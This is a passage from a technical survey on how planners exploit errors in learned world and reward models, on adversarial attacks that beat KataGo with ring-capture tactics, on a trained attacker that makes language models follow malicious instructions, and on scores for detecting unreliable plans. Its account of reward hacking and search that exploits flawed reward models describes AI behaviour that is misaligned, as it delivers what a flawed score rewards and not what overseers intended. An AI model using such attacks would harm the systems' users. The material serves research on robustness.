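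Lu and colleagues also found that their models' choices stopped improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas choices based on true outcomes kept improving. They attribute this to the planner repeatedly searching around its best candidates. Many of the final candidates are then almost equally good, so small errors determine which one it picks. In one task, giving a single model three times as many candidates left the success rate at about 89%, while combining the scores of three separately trained models raised it to 92%.

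The figure of 3.24 also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, but a model can be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place. If only one plan in 1,000 has an error, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 1 across all the plans, the model overrates that plan by about 31.6 more than it overrates the average plan. Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that this is the worst possible case for errors with that standard deviation.

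### An agent trained inside its own model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next moment of the game and whether the player dies. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside this model. In some simulated games, it used tricks that don't work in the real game, moving in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

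Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's *temperature*, which sets how random its predictions are. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was nearly perfect inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. A designer who relied on the scores inside the model would have picked the worst setting.

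Some of this came from the model itself. At a temperature of 0.10, its monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost every policy looked perfect and the model gave no useful guidance about how to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the controller's other exploits less reliable, but too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

The controller in this experiment learned its policy in advance and did not search for plans during play. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a policy can retain biases from its simulated training even if it no longer uses the model.

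### Longer search, worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that search just before they act. One common method samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan without letting the planner correct it during execution.

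In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of planning, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted final distance from the goal kept falling. For 122 of the 148 problems, at least one round produced a working plan, but the final plan failed on 64 of these.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. The failures in the two-room task occurred because some recorded positions in the training data did not match the images. After further training on corrected data, the success rate was 82%.

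Bakshi and Bose gave the planner a perfect simulator but an imperfect reward model, which they trained on comparisons between pairs of recordings. The planner then searched for actions that scored well on the reward model. The error here is in the reward rather than the world model, but planning selects for it in the same way. The table gives the real return from simulated tasks. When it searches harder, the planner gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

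| Task | Source of the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | human comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Running | true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopping | human comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Hopping | true reward | 575 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 artificial comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 artificial comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 artificial comparisons | 950 | 436 |
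| Sliding a plate | 2,000 artificial comparisons | 977 | 319 |

More data made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. In the hopping task, the planner also looked only 20 steps ahead and didn't foresee that the robot would fall, so hard search did worse even with the true reward.

The worst result came from a reward model trained on 300 comparisons that one of the researchers made by hand. The planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations. On its own, that policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but when the planner searched harder, the drawer stayed shut in all 20. The reward models in the study correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of the comparisons set aside for testing, so their test accuracy did not reveal failures like this.

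A more powerful search method doesn't always find larger errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners in a simulated navigation task. With the shortest look-ahead, every planner's predicted return was too high by 2.05 to 2.19. At longer look-aheads, a planner that follows the model's gradients overestimated returns slightly more than the others, but combining it with random sampling led to no more overestimation than sampling alone. Most of the excess probably came from the model's estimates of long-term value, which the researchers had deliberately fitted towards the high end, rather than from search.

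### Why a reversed ranking exists

These experiments leave open whether a good enough model could avoid the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models T and T′ *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Here J_T(π) is the value of policy π under model T. If T is the real world and T′ is the planner's model, π is better in the real world but π′ has the higher value under the planner's model. Unlike exploitability in poker, this involves no opponent.

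For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two doors, and can try to open the door or walk away. Opening it is worth 1. Door 1 really opens on 60% of tries and door 2 on 50%, but the model has these two numbers swapped. If the agent tries door 1 with probability x and door 2 with probability y, its average reward is

- in reality: 0.30x + 0.25y
- in the model: 0.25x + 0.30y

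The *gradient* of a value is the direction of change in the policy's probabilities that increases the value fastest. It is (0.30, 0.25) in reality and (0.25, 0.30) in the model. Because these directions differ, some changes improve one value and reduce the other. For example, if a policy that tries each door half the time switches to trying door 1 60% of the time and door 2 40%, its value rises to 0.28 in reality but falls to 0.27 in the model. The opposite switch lowers the real value to 0.27 and raises the model's value to 0.28, so the better of the two new policies has the lower value in the model.

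The same argument works at any policy where the two gradients point in different directions and all small changes to the policy are allowed. A reversal is impossible only if the models' gradients point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, as they would if the model's values for both doors were too low by the same factor. The paper proves that two such models rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so the values in a small region determine the values everywhere.

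The resulting theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. On such a set, any two transition models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain an open subset.

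### Finite sets and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the corresponding problem when the transition model is right but the reward function is wrong. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rewards, along with a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies. Under mild conditions, every reward function for such a set has an imperfect substitute that may rank two policies equally when one is better, but never ranks the worse one higher.

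*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that these conditions don't guarantee the same for transition models. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, which can be any numbers, but nonlinear in the transition probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to one. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and the third earns a reward in only one state. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are, so every model gives the same ranking, and no imperfect substitute of the kind Skalse and colleagues described can exist.

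No model can reverse a ranking in this counterexample, so it doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. When the set of policies is finite, a sufficiently accurate model cannot reverse any ranking. For example, if any two policies with different real values differ by at least 0.1, a model that is wrong by less than 0.05 about each policy cannot reverse any pair. An open subset has no smallest difference, so even a very accurate model can reverse policies whose real values are very close.

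The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. In the door example, both models give the highest value to trying every door, so a planner that uses the wrong model still makes the best possible choice, even though the model reverses many other pairs. If a planner picks the model's best policy and that policy is worse in reality than the real best one, the model must have reversed or tied those two policies. Reversals between other policies don't affect the planner's result. The theorem also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't formally apply to most robots.

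### A safe planning horizon

To rule out large reversals, the paper counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. Let δ be the model's one-step error, the most it can be wrong about the probability of any event at the next step, in any state and for any action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

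H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91.

The proof uses the simulation lemma, which limits how much one policy's value can differ between two models. A simple example shows that the limit is exact. An agent earns 1 at every step until it enters a dead state. One action is safe and the other has a 1% chance of leading to the dead state, but the model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is worth 11 and always choosing the risky one is worth 10. The model swaps these values too, so the reversal is exactly 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50, and the same 1% error produces a reversal of nearly 50.

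If the tolerance stays at 1, greater accuracy extends the horizon surprisingly little. The formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning 101 steps ahead requires a one-step error of 0.0001. If the designer instead allows reversals of up to one-eleventh of the largest possible total reward, as in the first case, an error of 0.001 is enough.

A designer would rarely know δ, because measuring it requires the true transition probabilities. δ also depends on the model's single worst prediction. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. Actual reversals may be much smaller than the formula allows. The paper gives two examples with a largest possible total reward of 10. In the first, the formula allows a reversal of 8.79, but the largest among the policies considered was 0.66. In the second, the formula allows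 8.52, and the largest was 4.35. The model with the larger one-step error had the smaller reversal.

The planner's loss can also exceed the tolerance. Suppose the risky action has a 1.99% chance of leading to the dead state, but the model's estimates are 0.99% for the risky action and 1% for the safe one. The one-step error is still 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, the risky action's value under the model is higher by about 0.01, which is far too little to count as a reversal under a tolerance of 1. But a planner that chooses the risky action earns 9.17 instead of 11.

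### Shorter planning with poorer models

The safe horizon fits the earlier finding that an agent with little data should plan less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains that finding by counting the policies that a model could make look best. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so unless there are ties, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are. As the discount factor increases, more policies become the best one under some possible transition model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number can reach at least 256 out of 1,024. Planning further ahead therefore has much the same effect as comparing more plans, because there are more policies that errors in the model could make look best.

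They prove that, with high probability, the planner's loss is at most

[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] · R + [2R/(1−γ)²] · √(ln(2SAN/p) / 2n)

Here γ_eval is the task's discount factor and γ is the one the planner uses. R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could look best. The model is based on n observations of each action in each state, and p is the chance that the limit fails. The first term is the possible loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls as γ rises. The second is the possible loss from errors in the model, which rises with γ and falls as data accumulate.

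Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a discount factor of 0.99, or an effective horizon of 100 steps. With 5 to 50 short records of experience, the best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, or fewer than three steps, and it rose as they added data. Choosing the planning discount factor by testing on held-out data came close to the best for each amount of data.

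The safe horizon doesn't account for the loss from ignoring later rewards. If the task has an effective horizon of 100 and the planner uses 11, the first term alone allows a loss of up to 89 times the largest reward. Short planning probably lost little in the random problems because each action's effects faded within a few steps. It could lose far more in a task where an early choice matters much later.

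A shorter horizon also doesn't fix every kind of model error. Jiang and colleagues studied errors caused by limited data, not by merged states. In the two-route problem, an agent that considers only the next reward still takes route 2 and goes, and loses 2.

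## Weak points found in superhuman Go programs and in general-purpose models

A planner can run into its model's errors by accident while searching for good plans, and an opponent can look for the same errors on purpose. In limit hold'em, researchers could compute the most damaging opponent exactly. Go has too many possible states for that, about 10¹⁷², so researchers have to train such an opponent instead.

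### Learning a best response

Any method for training a single agent can be used to look for a best response to a fixed strategy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play, for this purpose. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search's choices. The attacker works the same way, except that when its search reaches the opponent's turn, it takes the move from the opponent's policy. In games with hidden cards, it also infers the opponent's likely hand from that policy, as Lisý and Bowling's local attacker does in poker.

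The new attacker's winnings are likewise only a lower bound on exploitability, but in small games Timbers and colleagues could check how close the bound was. Against a program trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the attacker's winnings reached 93% of the program's exploitability in Leduc hold'em and 97% in Liar's Dice. A near-equilibrium strategy reached only 30% against the same program in Leduc, so an ordinary match against an almost perfect player would have left most of the weakness undetected.

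Learned attackers also miss weaknesses. In a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions, the learned attacker found only 69% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, while the local attacker found 99.1%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker did better, finding 98.9% compared with 64.6% for the local attacker. In chess, the learned attacker beat an early version of an AlphaZero replica but not versions with at least twice as much training, even though the replica was fairly weak. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

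Exploitability is a less informative measure for Go programs than for poker programs. If a program plays the same way every time, a best response to it either always wins or never does. A program that loses to one obscure line of play scores as badly as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

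### An opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

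*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training KataGo took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Even without looking ahead, its network could compete with top professionals. With 4,096 *visits* per move (a measure of how much it searches), it was much stronger than any human.

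The attacker's network started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Because a network that loses every game learns slowly, the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

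The first attacker was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against the version without search, but on a technicality. Under the scoring rules of computer Go, stones left on the board count even if human players would agree to remove them as dead. KataGo passed while some of the attacker's dead stones were still in KataGo's territory, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. Timbers and colleagues' attacker had won in much the same way. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the first attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

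The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The table gives this attacker's results against unpatched KataGo, to show that the patch had not caused the new weakness.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

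At ten million visits, KataGo would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help. It lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness.

### Groups that form a loop

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the group.

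People can use the attack without a computer. A Go expert on the research team learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The trained attacker, which had previously played only KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

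KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts constantly used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Players who are trying to play good Go have little reason to steer a game towards a large, unusual ring of stones.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

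In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
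| Extra training positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

For the defence in rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, a far higher share than in its public training. The final program beat all the earlier attackers almost every time. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much training computation as the program, still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

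The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at the level of top human players when it searched heavily. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer.

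The "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, exploits the rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had been almost certain to be captured survives.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

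### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's errors could come from too little search, too few examples of rings in its training, or a network that represents groups too crudely to recognise a ring. Lack of search is the easiest to assess. More search lowers the attacker's win rate, but even with ten million visits per move, KataGo wins only 28% of games. The search also relies on the network's evaluation of the positions where it stops looking ahead. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search will detect the danger only in lines that run almost to the capture.

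In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Wu suggested that the network had learned to count liberties locally, with each part of a group passing information to its neighbours. This method works in more than 99.9% of cases but may count the same liberties again when the information travels around a loop. Self-play would do little to correct the error because both sides use the same network. When one side wrongly rates a ring as safe, the other does too and is unlikely to attack it.

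Training on extra examples helped, as the rarity explanation predicts. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But rarity alone doesn't explain why the improvement carries over so poorly to new rings. The attackers in Tseng and colleagues' experiments varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, and can usually learn the idea from a few examples. KataGo's network needed new training for each variant, which suggests that it learned a collection of exceptions to its usual method rather than a general concept of a ring.

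Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The network therefore appears to detect the difference but not to use it properly in estimating whether the group will survive, so "merged states" describes its mistake only loosely.

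The gift attack is a clearer case of merging. The input includes the rule against repeated positions and markers for the moves it forbids, yet in these positions the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes. The rule almost never affects the result in ordinary positions, so ignoring it does almost no harm in self-play. Search corrects this error more easily than the ring error because this one lies only two or three moves deep.

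Convolution can't be the only cause, because the transformer-based program was vulnerable too. The vulnerable programs were all trained through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, though they don't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning. The experiments can't fully separate the effect of rings being rare from the effect of the network representing them crudely, because the two reinforce each other. The network keeps its crude method because rings are rare, and while it relies on that method, it learns little from one ring that applies to the next.

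### KataGo in 2026

Wu still describes the ring problem as unsolved. Rings can differ in size, eyes, liberties and the groups they are racing to capture, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. Even if KataGo handles most of them correctly, an attacker needs only one that the network gets wrong.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. The new design is unlikely to remove the weakness by itself, because greater strength did not protect the earlier networks and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness.

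Ordinary matches measure something different from vulnerability to the ring attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he won it by avoiding complicated fights and holding territory. Commentators had thought winning even one game would be a success. A much weaker player using the ring attack had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

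### Attackers for other systems

Attacks on other kinds of agents also have to suit the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents with six defences and tested them against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. A developer who tests a new defence with the attacker that worked best against an earlier one may therefore see an improvement that would disappear against a newly tuned attacker.

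Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), instead searches for a varied set of game situations in which an existing program plays badly.

Developers now also train models to attack general-purpose language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to make other models follow malicious instructions while those models learn to resist. The attacking model found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and on a real vending machine run by an AI system. GPT-5.6, which was trained against such attacks, resisted them much better, but its developers say robustness remains far from solved.

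### Does a model merge or split states?

An attack shows that a system fails somewhere, but not how it models the world internally. This is particularly hard to determine for language models, because they learn to predict the next item in a sequence without being given an explicit map or set of rules. A model may predict well because it has learned the underlying states, or because most predictions don't depend on them.

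A hypothetical city has 100 by 100 intersections, with streets running in all four directions except at the edges. A model that ignores its location and outputs a random direction will give a legal one 99% of the time, averaged over all intersections. It would get an almost perfect score on a test of single moves, even though it treats all 10,000 intersections as the same place.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues use two stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two routes end at the same intersection, as north then east and east then north do, the model should accept the same continuations after both. A model that accepts different continuations has split one state into two. If two routes end at different intersections, some continuation should be legal after only one of them, and a model that misses this has merged two states. The continuations may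 have to be long. In the imaginary city, telling two central intersections apart could take 50 moves in one direction.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns and usually found a valid route to the destination. But they did badly on stricter tests, and a map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

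The problem appeared when the researchers added detours, occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one so that it had to continue from a place off its own route. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the success rate of a model trained on efficient routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city coped far better, much as varied experience helped Suau and colleagues' agents on the icy maze. Efficient routes are better examples of driving, but training on them does less to make a model learn how the streets connect.

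In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues applied a related test to orbital mechanics. They trained a transformer on the paths of simulated planets, and it learned to predict later positions accurately. They then briefly trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has organised its predictions around Newton's laws. Its predicted forces were wrong, and the formulas that best fitted them differed from Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems.

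A model can predict how an orbit will continue without representing any forces. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and the ellipse is enough to predict where a lone planet will go next, but not if another massive body arrives. In the board game Othello, the same researchers found that models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Merging these boards doesn't make predictions of the next legal move worse, but the boards can lead to very different games.

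These were mostly small models trained for one task. The results show that a model can predict accurately with a badly distorted map, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in much larger models trained on far more varied data.

### What success at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world, whether or not its designers gave it one. Anyone who can observe how such an agent acts on different goals can calculate the world's transition probabilities from its choices. For these agents, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

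The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the state completely, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

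An agent's choices between two goals reveal the probabilities. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent is told to press it ten times, and its first action must commit it to having the door open either at most k times or more than k times. For k = 2, "more than" has a 62% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses it. For k = 3, "at most" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. The switch between k = 2 and k = 3 shows that the probability is close to 0.3. With more presses, the estimate is more precise.

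For an action whose true probability of leading to a particular next state is P, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for three values of P.

| True probability | Depth 101, failure rate 0 | Depth 101, failure rate 90% | Depth 10,001, failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.224 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
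| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

An agent that achieves very deep goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still contain an accurate model. The depth is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities.

The theorem requires the agent to succeed in the real world, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the real ones. Savage's account of rational choice, by contrast, can assign beliefs to anyone whose choices are consistent, even if those beliefs are false. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be false. The same procedure then recovers that model, mistakes included.

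No agent is likely to meet the theorem's standard for every goal. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals. But at every depth and with every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average. As goal depth n increased, their average error fell about in proportion to 1/√n, the rate the theorem gives.

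### What the theorem leaves open

A low average error can hide a mistake that misleads a planner. The experiment's world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If a model assigned probability 1 to the wrong next state for one action in one state, two of the 2,000 probabilities would be off by 1, and the average error would be only 0.001. That single mistake would still be enough to cut the safe planning horizon to two steps at a tolerance of 1.

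The limit is also weak for rare events. At depth 101, even an agent with a failure rate of zero may yield an estimate that is off by 0.014 for an event with a probability of 0.01, so a model in which the event never happens is within the limit. By the formula, the possible error falls below the event's probability only at a depth of about 200 for a one-in-100 event and about 2,000 for a one-in-1,000 event. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or some failures may never need to learn such rare transitions.

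The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover a world with an irreversible accident, such as the dead state in the earlier planning examples. It also doesn't cover hidden information or a world that changes. A Go program's world includes its opponent, so that world changes when the opponent starts building rings. KataGo also has the exact rules for how stones move on and off the board, and its error is in judging who will win.

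The largest gap concerns the goals. The proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition, but those goals must depend on that transition. A warehouse robot might complete thousands of different deliveries without ever having to use a fire door. Its success would show that it had learned the aisles and shelves, but its internal model could represent the door in any way, or not at all.

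The theorem does imply that an agent with badly merged states must fail at some deep enough goal, provided the world meets the other assumptions. In the two-route problem, an agent that treats x and y as one place can reliably arrive somewhere and stay there, and its error will show only when someone asks it to reach x.

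## Detecting that a model cannot be trusted for a decision

A trained attacker can find some of a system's weak points before deployment, but it may miss others, and the world may change afterwards. Developers therefore also want a warning while the system is choosing or acting. Most methods compute a score for how unreliable the model may be for each prediction or plan. When the score is high, the system can choose another plan, fall back on a familiar action or stop.

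Researchers often grade such scores by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for good cases.

### Disagreement among several models

One common score measures how much predictions vary among several models trained on different samples of the same data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently where data are scarce. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses five prediction networks, each trained on its own random resample of the records, and cuts simulated runs short when the variance of their predictions exceeds a threshold. All five networks receive the same summary of the past, so none can use a distinction that the summary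 leaves out.

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. *DEUP* (2021) points out that the variance doesn't show the failure if all the networks fail systematically. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) traces this to the networks all coming from the same family of hypotheses. In an experiment with almost noise-free artificial data, *Position* (2025) found a region where the predictions were clearly wrong but the networks still agreed. The ensemble attributed much of the error to random noise.

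Even where disagreement does reflect ignorance, the danger can be elsewhere. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, which it sensed with 32 laser beams. The planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and added a penalty for a warning score. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, out of 200 per setting.

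| Weight of the penalty | Model disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

With this many runs, a rise from 26% to 34% could be partly luck, but penalising disagreement clearly didn't make the robot safer. Disagreement was high where the surroundings were hard to predict, and its correlation with closeness to a collision was only 0.11. Avoiding disagreement therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, including narrow corridors near moving obstacles. Wang limits the conclusion to problems with hidden information and sudden failures such as crashes, and says the penalty works better when the agent sees everything and the dynamics are smooth.

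Wang also suggests measuring how well a score predicts the real outcome on separate records before using it, and rejecting it if its AUROC is below 0.65. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.60 here, compared with 0.97 for the collision predictor, a small network trained on the outcomes of earlier runs.

### Unfamiliar situations

*Novelty detection* checks whether a predicted situation resembles the training data. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a network to compress and then reconstruct the situations the world model had learned from. Such a network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar situations badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. Their planner penalizes a plan by this score, multiplied by a weight, for every state the plan is predicted to pass through.

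Jing and Boularias compared this planner with the same one without the score, using small training sets of random actions so that the world model would be imperfect. A simulated robot had to push particles, push a rope or move a cloth into a target shape. With the score, the average distance from the target fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for the particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth. This is weak evidence, because each average covers only five scenes and comes from whichever of four weights for the score worked best on that task. With a different weight, the particles ended up further from the target (0.422) than without the score. Jing and Boularias also note that the method steers the planner away from unseen states even when they would be good.

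Novelty scores can miss a failing plan if its predicted states look familiar. In the two-room task, where longer search had made plans worse, Tian and colleagues tested whether these scores could separate failing plans from working ones. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. The planner had searched for actions whose predicted result looked like the goal, so failing plans also had realistic predicted endings, even though those endings didn't occur when the plans were carried out.

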